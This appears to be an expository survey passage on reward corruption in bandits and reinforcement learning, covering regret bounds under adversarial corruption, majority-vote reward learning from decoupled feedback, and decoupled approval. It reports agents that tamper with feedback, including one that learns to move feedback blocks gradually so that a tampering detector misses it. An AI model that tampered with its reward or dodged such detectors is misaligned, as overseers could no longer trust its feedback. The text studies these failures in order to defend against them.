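The model suits cases where most of the data are sound. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a certain advertisement but never clicks on it, so that the advertising platform's algorithm favours a competitor. In another of their examples, the corruption is unintentional. Construction next door makes a restaurant less pleasant for a time, which gives a recommendation system misleading evidence about it.

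### What the adversary sees

In the four steps above, the adversary acts before the agent draws its option. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) calls this a weak adversary. A strong adversary acts after the draw, so it can save its corruption budget for rounds in which the agent draws an option it is targeting.

Suppose there are 100 options, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others always give 0. Whenever the agent tries the good option, a strong adversary changes the reward to 0. All 100 options then look the same and, as in the earlier example with 100 states, there is at least one that the agent tries in no more than a hundredth of the rounds. If that is the good one, a budget of 50 lasts for about 5,000 rounds, and the agent loses an average of nearly 1 per round. A weak adversary doesn't know when the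 agent will try the good option, so it has to change that option's reward in every round to hide it completely, and the same budget lasts for 50 rounds.

A strong adversary also does more harm to algorithms that correct for rare choices. Many bandit algorithms divide an observed reward by the probability of the option they drew, so that options they seldom try still get unbiased estimates. If the probability is 0.01, the reward is multiplied by 100, and so is any change to it. Di and Gu point out that a weak adversary gains nothing from this, because it has to choose its corruption before the draw, and the option is drawn on average only once in a hundred rounds.

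### Which reward counts

How regret depends on $C$ also varies with the reward used to measure it. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a simple lower bound on regret measured in true reward. One option always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, which uses a budget of about $C$. Both options then appear to pay 1 half of the time in these rounds, so the agent can't tell which is better. As with states A and B earlier, it chooses wrongly at least half of the time in one of the two possible cases, and so loses at least $C$. No algorithm can avoid a loss of this order, even if it knows $C$.

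The same $2C$ rounds add no regret on average when regret is measured in observed reward, because both options yield 1/2. Exp3, an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may choose freely, keeps this regret to the order of $\sqrt t$ however large $C$ is. This does not contradict the lower bound. Gupta and colleagues explain that such an algorithm loses reward in the unaltered rounds and makes up for it in the altered ones.

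The appropriate measure depends on who receives the altered reward. An advertising platform doesn't want to be credited with fraudulent clicks, and Gupta and colleagues argue that only the uncorrupted rewards should count in such cases. The same applies to any agent whose designers judge it by true reward. The two measures differ by at most order $C$, so adding a term of order $C$ to a bound on one gives a bound on the other.

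### The cost of exploring with two options

Suppose there are two options whose true means differ by a gap $g$. The agent tries each of them $n$ times and then commits to the one with the higher average for the rest of the run. Leave noise aside for the moment. The adversary can lower the rewards of the better option and raise those of the worse one, but the changes add up to at most $C$, so the difference between the two averages shifts by at most $C/n$. The agent is certain to choose correctly if

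$$\frac{C}{n} < g, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > \frac{C}{g}$$

While it explores, the agent loses $g$ in each of its $n$ trials of the worse option, for a total loss of $ng$, which is a little more than $C$. This total does not depend on the size of the gap, because with a smaller gap the agent needs more trials but loses less in each.

Suppose two options have true mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, so the gap is $g=0.1$, and the adversary can change rewards by a total of $C=50$ over 100,000 rounds. The agent needs more than 500 trials of each option, which adds a little over 50 to its regret. If it makes only 400, the adversary can lower each reward from the better option by 0.125, using exactly 50. The better option then appears to have a mean of 0.475, so the agent commits to the other one and loses 0.1 in each of the remaining 99,200 rounds. The shorter exploration reduces regret by about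 10, but the wrong choice adds 9,920.

Noise adds a second term. By a standard inequality for averages of bounded random variables, the difference between two averages of $n$ rewards falls short of its mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at most $\delta$. The agent therefore chooses correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n} < g$$

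Making each term smaller than $g/2$ is enough, so $n$ need only exceed the larger of $4\ln(1/\delta)/g^2$ and $2C/g$. The regret from exploring, $ng$, is then of order $\ln(1/\delta)/g + C$, where the first term comes from noise and the second from corruption. Much of the later research tried to keep this additive form in harder problems.

If the agent accepts an error probability of one in 100,000, it needs about 1,150 trials of each option without corruption, for a regret of 115. With a corruption budget of 50, it needs about 2,030 trials of each, for a regret of 203. An agent that ignored corruption and stopped at 1,150 trials would still usually be right, because the adversary could shift the difference in average reward by only 0.043. But the guaranteed bound on its error probability would rise from 0.001 percent to about 2.5 percent.

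### Why little exploration makes an agent easy to mislead

If we ignore noise, exploration adds $ng$ to the agent's regret, and the adversary needs the same amount of total corruption to reverse the comparison. An agent that incurs less regret from exploring can therefore be misled with less corruption.

Standard bandit algorithms explore very little. The best known is UCB (upper confidence bound), which applies the optimism of UCRL2 to a single state. Another is active arm elimination, which tries all options in turn and drops each one once its observed rewards are clearly worse than another's. Without corruption, both try a worse option only about $\ln(t)/g^2$ times, ignoring constants. With $g=0.1$, this is 1,150 trials in a run of 100,000 rounds and 2,300 in a run of ten billion. The budget needed to mislead the agent rises from 115 to 230, while the loss from a permanent mistake rises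 from about 10,000 to a billion. Active arm elimination cannot recover from such a mistake, because it never retries an option it has dropped.

Lykouris and colleagues prove that every algorithm with logarithmic regret in the absence of corruption has this weakness, even if regret is measured in observed reward. Their proof uses two options, one of which looks slightly worse, so the agent tries it only about $\log t$ times in the run. If the run is divided into periods, each twice as long as all the earlier ones together, the number of periods is also of order $\log t$, so in at least one of them the agent tries that option only a few times. The option is actually the better one, but the adversary makes it look worse until that period begins and then stops. The agent tries it so rarely during the period that it has a fair chance of not noticing the change. If it does not notice, it loses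 about twice as much in that period as it can have gained before, so its regret is of order $C$.

### When the agent doesn't know the budget

The agent in the two-option example has to know both $g$ and $C$ to choose $n$. Active arm elimination can do without $g$. It keeps a confidence interval around the average of each option and drops an option when its interval lies entirely below that of another. To allow for corruption, Lykouris and colleagues extend the interval on each side to

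$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2Kt/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials of the option so far. With two options this gives the same kind of bound as before, $\ln(t/\delta)/g + C$ up to constants.

The agent still has to know $C$. If its value is too high, it incurs extra regret guarding against corruption that never happens, and if its value is too low, the guarantee fails. For example, if an agent prepares for a budget of 50 and makes 2,030 trials, an adversary with a budget of a little more than 200 can mislead it for the rest of the run.

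The main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues does not require the value of $C$. It runs about $\log_2 t$ copies of active arm elimination, called layers, and in each round picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$ (the small remaining probability goes to layer 1). Each layer learns only from the rounds in which it is picked. A weak adversary can't know which layer will receive an altered reward, so layer $\ell$ receives only a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the corruption on average. With a corruption budget of 50, layer 6 receives at most about $50/64\approx 0.8$ on average. Its data are nearly free of corruption, though the adversary may have altered most of layer 1's data.

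Faster layers drop options sooner, but corruption can more easily make them drop the wrong ones, so when a layer drops an option, all faster layers drop it too. If the algorithm picks a layer with no options left, it plays an option that remains in a slower layer. An adversary may cause layer 1 to drop the best option, but a slower layer eventually drops the worse ones, and the algorithm returns to the best.

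However, the slow layer takes a long time to reject a bad option, because it needs about $\ln(t)/g^2$ trials of that option and acts in only about one round in $C$. In the other rounds, the agent may be following layers whose reward data the adversary has corrupted. The regret bound therefore contains the product $C\ln(t)/g$, with further factors for the number of options and another logarithm. For $g=0.1$, $C=50$ and 100,000 rounds, that product is about 5,750, while the sum $C+\ln(t)/g$ is about 165.

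Gupta and colleagues restored a bound in which the corruption term is added to the usual regret. Their algorithm, BARBAR (for "Bad Arms get Recourse"), works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. At the end of an epoch, it estimates every option's gap from that epoch's data alone. In the next epoch, it tries each option in inverse proportion to the square of its estimated gap. Options that look bad still get a few trials in every epoch, so the algorithm can later correct a wrong estimate.

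Corruption in one epoch distorts the estimates for the next. After that, its influence on the estimates shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch while the epochs grow by a factor of four, so the extra regret halves each time and adds up to a multiple of $C$. With $\Delta_a$ for the gap of option $a$, and leaving out logarithms, the bound is

$$K\,C + \sum_{a}\frac{1}{\Delta_a}$$

where the sum is over all options except the best.

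BARBAR can actually incur the factor $K$. If the adversary makes the best of ten options look worthless for one long epoch, all ten look alike, and the algorithm tries each of them about $C$ times in the next epoch. Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound of only order $C$, and they can remove the factor $K$ if the agent knows $C$, the smallest gap or the highest mean. They leave open whether it can be avoided in general.

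The theorem's constants also matter. With those constants and a failure probability of 5 percent, BARBAR tries each option in the earlier example about 8,800 times in its first epoch and about 35,000 times in its second. After 100,000 rounds, it is still choosing evenly between them and has lost about 5,000 in reward. A designer could choose smaller constants, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

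### Corruption in environments with several states

An agent in a bandit can try any option at any time, but in an MDP it must first reach a state where the action is available, and the adversary may interfere with that too. Most results for MDPs assume episodes of $H$ steps with a reset after each one, so the agent cannot be trapped beyond the end of an episode.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gives the first useful bound for episodes in which the adversary may alter both rewards and transitions. The budget $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes. The adversary may replace the whole MDP in each of them, so a total loss of order $CH$ is unavoidable.

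The layers of the bandit algorithm don't carry over directly, for two reasons. First, active elimination picks at random among the actions it hasn't dropped, so it seldom reaches a state that requires one particular sequence of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, it gets there about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues therefore combine elimination with optimism, so that each layer follows the most promising policy among the actions that slower layers still allow.

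The other difficulty is that a slow layer has to correct a fast one in the states the fast one visits, but the slow layer's own policy may never reach those states. The algorithm therefore switches layers during an episode. It starts with the fastest layer and, at each step, switches to a slower one with small probability. The slower layer then acts from the state the faster one reached and learns what is possible from there.

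If $t$ now counts episodes and we ignore factors other than $t$ and $C$, their bound is $(1+C)\sqrt t + C^2$. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removed the product of $C$ and $\sqrt t$, leaving $\sqrt t + C^2$. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to $\sqrt t + C$ without needing to know $C$.

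The algorithm runs several base algorithms side by side, each with its own assumption about the total corruption $C$. A base algorithm that assumes little corruption learns quickly but can fail if there is more, while one that assumes a lot tolerates more corruption but learns slowly. Each has a regret bound that holds if its assumption is true. If one earns so much less reward than another that its bound cannot hold, its assumption must be false, and the main algorithm stops using it.

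The table compares the three formulas over a million episodes, with a maximum reward of 1 per episode. The numbers leave out constants and the size of the MDP, so they are meaningful only for comparing columns. A dash marks a bound above 1,000,000, which every agent satisfies.

| Budget $C$ | $(1+C)\sqrt t + C^2$ | $\sqrt t + C^2$ | $\sqrt t + C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
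| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | – | – | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in an episode by how far the adversary can shift the expected value of an action, which covers changes to both rewards and transitions. They note that a lower bound by Wu and colleagues (2021) has the same form, $\sqrt t + C$. Later work can therefore improve the factors that depend on the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, but not the worst-case dependence on $t$ and $C$.

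Corrupted transitions are harder to handle than corrupted rewards. If the adversary can choose the rewards freely but cannot alter the transitions, algorithms like Exp3 still achieve regret of order $\sqrt t$ in observed reward. If it can choose the transitions freely, sublinear regret is impossible. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) connects the two cases with a regret bound of order $\sqrt t + C^P$, where $C^P$ measures only the corruption of the transitions. Corrupting the rewards does not increase this bound, because regret is measured in the rewards the adversary chose.

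A more recent result also depends on this way of counting regret. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) studies episodes in which the transitions are fixed but unknown and the adversary alters only the losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Its bound has the form $U+\sqrt{UC}$, where $U$ is the bound without corruption and grows only as the square of $\log t$. If $U$ were 100 and $C$ were 10,000, the bound would be 1,100, far less than the loss of order $C$ that no agent can avoid in true reward. A guarantee in true reward requires adding a term of order $C$, which removes most of the improvement.

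### Options that share features

When there are too many options to try each one, an agent has to generalise. The standard model is the linear bandit, in which $d$ numbers describe each option and the mean reward is a weighted sum of them, so the agent needs to learn only the $d$ weights. But one altered reward then distorts the estimates even for options the agent has never tried. Wei and colleagues show that when the options on offer change from round to round, straightforward extensions of the usual algorithms can have regret of order $\sqrt{Ct}$. For $C=100$ and a million rounds, that is 10,000, compared with 1,100 for $\sqrt t + C$.

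Di and Gu settle the rates for a difficult version of this problem, in which the weights themselves may change from round to round and a strong adversary alters what the agent observes. Up to logarithms, their bound is

$$d\sqrt t + d\,C$$

and no algorithm can do better than this, even if the weights are fixed. The best earlier result had $\sqrt{d^3t}$ in place of $d\sqrt t$. The term $dC$ comes from the advantage that a strong adversary had in the example with 100 options: while the good option is hidden, each unit of budget covers about $d$ rounds. Against a weak adversary the best possible bound is $d\sqrt t+\sqrt d\,C$. With $d=100$ and a budget of 50, the corruption terms are 5,000 and 500, although the weak adversary's budget also has to cover changes to options that the agent doesn't choose.

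Di and Gu's algorithm must know $C$. It also works with a finite list of options, which must grow exponentially with $d$ to cover a continuous range. It is an open question whether an algorithm that runs in reasonable time can achieve the same rate.

### A reward that is always wrong

All the bounds on regret in true reward contain a term of at least order $C$, so they guarantee that average regret tends to zero only if $C$ grows more slowly than $t$. A sensor that sticks for 50 steps until someone repairs it adds at most 50 to $C$, however long the run. Corruption at a steady rate instead makes $C$ grow in proportion to $t$. For an adversary that contaminates each round with probability $\eta$, Gupta and colleagues obtain a bound of order $\eta t$ plus the usual noise term. If 1 percent of clicks are fraudulent indefinitely, the bound on average regret levels off at around 0.01.

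In a CRMDP, a corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit. The boat race can be treated as a bandit with two options, where racing gives a reward of 0.8 and circling appears to give 1 but truly gives 0, so the true gap $g$ is 0.8. Each trial of circling adds 1 to the corruption in the agent's data, so after $n$ trials of each option the total corruption $C$ is $n$. The condition for a correct choice, $C/n<g$, becomes $1<0.8$, which is false for every $n$. More generally, if a state inflates its reward by a fixed amount $c$ on every visit, then $C/n=c$, which does not depend on the number of trials. The observed rewards therefore rank the options correctly if $c$ is smaller than the gap, but if $c$ is larger, no amount of exploration corrects the ranking.

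The regret bounds also become uninformative in the boat race. The reward for circling is false in every round, so $C=t$, and a bound of $\sqrt t + C$ exceeds the largest regret that any agent could have. Algorithms that need no value for $C$ have the same problem. Their designers don't have to guess the corruption budget, but the guarantee is still useful only when the true budget is small.

A regret bound of order $C$ does not ensure that the agent leaves the lagoon, even if $C$ counts only the corruption that the agent receives, as the budget for a strong adversary does. An agent that stays away from the lagoon would then face hardly any corruption, but an agent that circles there for all $t$ rounds receives corruption of $t$ and has a regret of $0.8t$, which satisfies the bound.

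## Learning the true reward by checking it from several states

An agent with ordinary reward feedback can check whether the lagoon is really worth 1 per step only by going there and reading the reward again, and it reads 1 every time. Everitt and colleagues call a state self-observing if the agent can learn its reward only while in that state. Every reading of the lagoon's reward therefore passes through the lagoon's own corruption function, and the agent has no readings from other states to compare it with. Their remedy is to let the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another.

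### Decoupled feedback

A CRMDP with decoupled feedback has a separate observed reward function for each state the agent may be in. Write $\hat R_s(s')$ for the reward that the agent, while in $s$, observes for $s'$. At each step in $s$, the environment picks a state $s'$ at random and shows the agent the pair

$$\big\langle s',\, \hat R_s(s') \big\rangle$$

The second entry may be blank, which means the agent can't observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$. The designers still judge the agent by the true reward of the states it visits.

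"Corrupt" now describes the state from which the agent observes rewards. In a corrupt state, the agent may observe false rewards for any state, including its own, while in an uncorrupted state every reward it observes is either true or blank. The robot from the earlier example might ask a person in the kitchen for the true reward for standing in the shower. The short circuit happens only in the shower, so it doesn't affect the answer.

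One can draw this as an observation graph, with an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$. With ordinary feedback, each state's only arrow leads back to itself. With decoupled feedback, several arrows may lead to the same state, and the agent can compare the rewards it observes for that state from each starting point.

The No Free Lunch theorem also holds in this setting. If every state may be corrupt, they may all give the same false reward for the lagoon, and the agent can't distinguish this from a world without corruption. Everitt and colleagues therefore still assume limited corruption, with known safe states and at most $q$ corrupt states among the rest. They consider this assumption most natural for faulty sensors, because such a fault depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is asking about.

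### Two states, at most one of them corrupt

Suppose there are two states, the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. With decoupled feedback, it observes both states' rewards from each state, and both times it observes 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The table lists the four possible true reward functions and the states that would have to be corrupt to produce these observations.

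| True reward of state 1 | True reward of state 2 | Corrupt states, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | none |
| 0 | 0 | state 2 | both |
| 1 | 1 | state 1 | both |
| 1 | 0 | both | both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the agent can exclude every row that requires two corrupt states. This leaves three candidates for the true reward under ordinary feedback and one under decoupled feedback.

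The ambiguity is harmless in this example because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 under all three candidates. It becomes a problem when the robot earns 0.8 for cooking in the kitchen and observes a reward of 1 in the shower, where the true reward is 0. If one room may be corrupt, these observations are consistent with a true shower reward of either 1 or 0, and a robot that trusts the shower reading loses 0.8 per step compared with cooking.

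In this case, decoupled feedback from two rooms isn't enough to identify the shower's true reward. The robot observes a reward of 0 for the shower from the kitchen and 1 from the shower itself, so it knows that one of the rooms is corrupt, but not which one. The two-state example worked only because the observations agreed. If the robot could also observe the shower from a third room, it could identify the true reward, since two of the three observations must then be true.

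### When a majority vote is enough

Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let $D$ be the largest diameter of any environment in the class, and suppose it is finite. Suppose also that at least one of the following holds for every state $s'$:

- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from some safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

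Then there is a policy that learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

The proof has to show that the observations determine the true reward and that the agent can collect them all. If the agent observes $s'$ from a safe state, it takes the observed reward as true. Otherwise it has at least $2q+1$ observations, of which at most $q$ are false. The other observations, at least $q+1$ of them, all give the true reward. A false value can appear at most $q$ times, even if every corrupt state gives the same one, so the majority value is the true reward.

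Everitt and colleagues mention that the agent could sometimes manage with fewer observations by working out which states are corrupt and excluding them. Suppose $q=1$ and the agent observes some reward from states 1, 2 and 3. If state 3 disagrees with the other two, it is the corrupt one. The agent can then trust anything it observes from state 1, even when it has no other observation to compare it with.

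If the limit $q$ is too low, the agent can permanently accept a false reward. Suppose the designers assume at most two corrupt states and the agent can observe each reward from five states, but three of the five are corrupt. If those three give the same false value, the agent accepts it, and further visits only repeat the same five votes. If they give three different false values, no value receives three votes, and the agent can infer that the assumption is false.

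### How long the learning takes

In the proof, the agent collects its observations by choosing actions uniformly at random until it has seen every pair of a current state $s$ and an observed state $s'$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the expected time is bounded as follows:

1. From anywhere, some policy reaches $s$ in at most $D$ expected steps. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its mean, that policy arrives within $2D$ steps with probability at least 1/2.
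2. Random actions coincide with that policy for $2D$ steps in a row with probability $1/A^{2D}$. In every stretch of $2D$ steps, the agent therefore reaches $s$ with probability at least $1/(2A^{2D})$.
3. The expected number of stretches until it does so is at most $2A^{2D}$, which makes $4DA^{2D}$ steps.
4. On each visit to $s$, the agent sees the reward of a particular $s'$ with probability $1/S$, so it needs $S$ visits on average.
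5. There are $S^2$ pairs. Adding up their expected times gives at most

$$4\,D\,A^{2D}\,S^3$$

For 5 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 3, the bound is 768 steps to reach a particular state, 3,840 to see a particular pair and 96,000 to see every pair. The agent doesn't need to know the transition function, and it can tell when it has finished by keeping a list of the pairs it has seen.

The bound is loose because it adds up the waiting times as if the agent looked for one pair after another, when the agent actually collects them all in the same walk. The larger problem is that the bound grows quickly with the diameter. With the same 5 states and 2 actions, a diameter of 10 gives 5.2 billion steps, and a diameter of 20 gives about 11 quadrillion. The walk also needs an environment without traps, because an agent that acts at random will eventually fall into any trap it can reach.

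The bound is exponential because the agent walks at random, not because the reward is corrupted. An agent could instead run UCRL2 with an artificial reward of 1 in the state it wants to visit and 0 everywhere else. The best policy for that reward returns to the state at least once every $D+1$ steps on average. UCRL2's regret bound then implies that, with high probability, the agent reaches the state within on the order of $D^4S^2A$ steps, ignoring logarithms. This bound is far smaller than the exponential one when the diameter is large, but in the five-state example UCRL2's constants make it much larger than 768.

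### From the true reward to vanishing regret

Once the agent knows the true reward function, it faces an ordinary MDP with unknown transitions. Everitt and colleagues have it run UCRL2 with the learned rewards from then on. They set the permitted probability of failure to $1/\sqrt t$ for a run of $t$ steps. If UCRL2 fails, regret is at most $t$, so failures add at most $t/\sqrt t=\sqrt t$ to expected regret. The learning phase adds at most 1 per step. The total is

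$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)\;\le\; 4DA^{2D}S^3 \;+\; c\,DS\sqrt{A\,t\log t}\;+\;\sqrt t$$

with $c = 34\sqrt{3/2}\approx 42$. Only the last two terms grow with $t$, and both grow more slowly than $t$, so average regret tends to zero. The agent pays once for learning the true reward, at a price that may be exponential in the diameter, and afterwards does about as well as UCRL2 would without corruption.

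In the five-state example, the bound on average regret after a billion steps is about 0.13, of which the learning phase contributes only 0.0001. With a diameter of 20, the bound on the learning phase alone exceeds 1 per step until $t$ passes 11 quadrillion, so the theorem guarantees nothing before then.

Everitt and colleagues state their regret theorem for the CR agent, the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward and failed so badly with ordinary feedback. Its prior $b$ gives every environment a positive probability. Let $B(t)$ be the bound above. By definition, no agent has a lower expected regret under $b$ than the CR agent, so its expected regret is also at most $B(t)$. A single environment $\mu$ contributes $b(\mu)$ times its regret to that expectation, and no environment contributes a negative amount. Hence

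$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi^{\mathrm{CR}},t)\;\le\;\frac{B(t)}{b(\mu)}$$

The paper's proof argues by contradiction but reaches the same result. An environment with a prior probability of one in a thousand has a regret bound a thousand times as large, but its average regret still tends to zero. The agent's observations eventually overcome a wrong prior here, whereas with ordinary feedback a wrong prior about the twins did as much damage after a million laps as at the start.

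However, the argument doesn't quite prove the theorem as stated, which claims that worst-case average regret tends to zero for any countable class. In a finite class, dividing $B(t)$ by the smallest prior probability gives one bound for all environments. In an infinite class, the probabilities sum to 1, so they come arbitrarily close to zero. At every $t$, some environments therefore have $b(\mu)<B(t)/t$, and for these the bound $B(t)/b(\mu)$ exceeds $t$ and doesn't restrict the regret. The proof shows that average regret tends to zero in each environment, but not that it does so uniformly across the class.

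The claim may still be true for infinite classes, but it would need a further argument. Finitely many states and possible rewards allow only finitely many true and observed reward functions, so the gap arises only when the class contains infinitely many transition functions. The agent that explores at random and then runs UCRL2 avoids this problem because $B(t)$ depends only on $S$, $A$, $D$ and $t$.

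### Which kinds of feedback meet the condition

With ordinary rewards, the agent can observe each state from only one state, itself. Since $1 > 2q$ only if $q = 0$, the condition holds only if every state is safe or none is corrupt.

An agent does much better when a person occasionally gives it a careful evaluation of a state, as in one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning. If the agent can receive these evaluations in a safe state, such as the laboratory, that one state is enough for it to learn the reward of every state.

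Learning values from stories can meet the other half of the condition, because the agent can hear stories in many places and a story can describe almost any state. If up to ten states may be corrupt, the agent needs to hear about each state in at least 21 places. Everitt and colleagues imagine a state in which the agent hears only stories about its own greatness. The agent would hear different stories elsewhere, so a majority vote would reject the ones from this state.

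A supervisor's actions are less reliable evidence. When a person chooses one action over another, an observer learns something about the states those actions lead to, but little about states many steps away. The agent may therefore have evidence about a given state from only a few neighbouring states, possibly fewer than the vote requires.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations solve the problem of faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions, and that combining several sources is probably safest. They note that people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

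This seems right for faulty sensors, but the vote counts reports from different states, which may not be independent. A story that wrongly praises a behavior is equally wrong wherever the agent hears it, and a supervisor who misjudges the lagoon will misjudge it from every state. By the definition above, every state in which the agent hears the error is then corrupt, so $q$ may be as large as the number of states. In the boat race, for example, an agent that could look up the game's score for the lagoon while out on the course would still find 1, because the game awards points for the wrong thing. The agent would have to learn what the designers intended from another source. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors by supervisors or storytellers probably need different assumptions.

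### An agent misled by a person's actions

According to Everitt and colleagues, researchers have disagreed about whether agents that infer rewards from human behaviour can be fooled in this way. Some consider these agents immune, because they treat what they see only as evidence and gain nothing by corrupting it. Others think they are as vulnerable as any agent that learns from rewards. The paper disproves immunity with a counterexample in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person who knows the true reward acts in the same environment as the agent.

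There are two states. The agent can go to either one or stay in it, whatever the person does. It can also wait, and if it waits in state 2, the person's action influences where they both end up. The person has one action that favours state 1 and another that favours state 2, but the agent doesn't know how reliable these actions are. Whenever it waits in state 2, it sees the person choose the action that favours state 2, and half of the time they end up in state 1 anyway. Two hypotheses explain this:

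| | State 2 is corrupt | State 2 is not corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| State the person prefers | State 1 | State 2 |
| Person's real action | Favours state 1 | Favours state 2 |
| Action the agent sees | Favours state 2 | Favours state 2 |
| Chance that the real action leads to state 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the left-hand column, the agent misperceives the person, who is trying to leave and succeeds half the time. In the right-hand column, the agent sees correctly, and the person is trying to stay and fails half the time. Both hypotheses predict the same observations forever. An agent that considers corruption less likely than no corruption concludes that the person likes state 2, so it stays there. If the left-hand column is true, the agent's regret is as large as possible.

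State 1 is not corrupt, but the person's actions have no effect there, so the agent learns nothing about the person's preferences from it. All the evidence about both states comes from state 2. The vote needs three observation points when $q=1$, and the agent has only one.

The deception also works only if the agent does not know the transition probabilities. Under the left-hand hypothesis, the action that favours state 2 would always keep the person in state 2. An agent that knew this would notice that the person often ends up in state 1 and infer that it had misread them. Everitt and colleagues remark that their construction is considerably more involved than a corrupt state for an ordinary reward learner, which requires only one inflated reading. Agents that learn from people's actions may therefore be less vulnerable, though they are not immune.

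### Decoupled approval

The majority vote requires the agent to visit every state, which is infeasible in large environments. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a form of decoupling that works with neural networks. The agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to choose the action with the highest expected approval in the current state.

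In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and submits the other, called the query, for rating. It learns only from this rating. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds an amount to the rating that depends on the state the agent has reached but not on the query. For example, a button might raise every rating by 10.

Suppose that working has an approval of 1, while pressing the button has an approval of 0 and adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. An agent that receives ratings for the actions it takes observes 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Suppose instead that its queries are independent of the actions it takes, and that it presses the button a tenth of the time. The button then adds an average of 1 to both ratings, so the agent observes an average of 2 for working and 1 for pressing. Working stays ahead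 by an average of 1 however often the agent presses the button.

The same reasoning applies to policy gradients, a method that raises the probability of an action in proportion to its rating. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big]+\mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k|s)\big]$$

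The query is independent of the action taken, so the last term splits into two factors. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1. On average, the agent therefore learns exactly what it would without tampering. For a decoupled version of Q-learning, Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between the agent's estimates for any two actions converges to the true difference in approval.

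These results allow every state to be corrupt by any amount, whereas the vote requires a limit on the number of corrupt states. However, the results severely restrict the form of the corruption. They describe the direction and limit of learning but not its speed, so they provide no regret bound.

Uesato and colleagues think the restriction is too strong for many real settings. It excludes self-aggrandising actions, which raise the rating only for queries about themselves. If the button in the example added 10 only to queries about pressing it, an agent that pressed it a fraction $p$ of the time would observe an average of $10p$ for pressing and 1 for working. If $p$ were below 0.1, the agent would still learn to work, but above 0.1 it would learn to press the button more and more. They suspect that guarantees may survive if such actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof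 to others.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing or throwing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10. In their main task, small apples give a reward of 1, and a large apple behind a locked door gives 10 and ends the episode.

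| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't falsify | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from approval alone. An agent that considers only immediate approval doesn't make detours to reach the blocks, but it tampers when it comes across them. Decoupling removes more than half of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it lowers the tampering rate to that of an agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Each figure averages only two training runs, and the small difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is within the variation between runs.

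The approval in this experiment came from the agent in the last row of the table, which Uesato and colleagues had trained on true rewards received directly instead of through the blocks. The results therefore show that an agent can make good use of accurate approval, but they don't show that people can provide it. A person may even find a decoupled query harder to rate, because the agent usually doesn't carry out the action, so the person has to imagine its consequences.

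For comparison, Uesato and colleagues also trained a tampering detector and penalised an ordinary reward learner whenever the detector detected tampering. That agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes. It learned to move the blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode.

### Paying to see a reward

Monitored MDPs also separate the reward an agent earns from the reward it observes, and sometimes the agent observes no reward at all. A second process, the monitor, determines what the agent observes. The monitor has its own states, which the agent's actions can change, and using it may reduce the agent's total reward.

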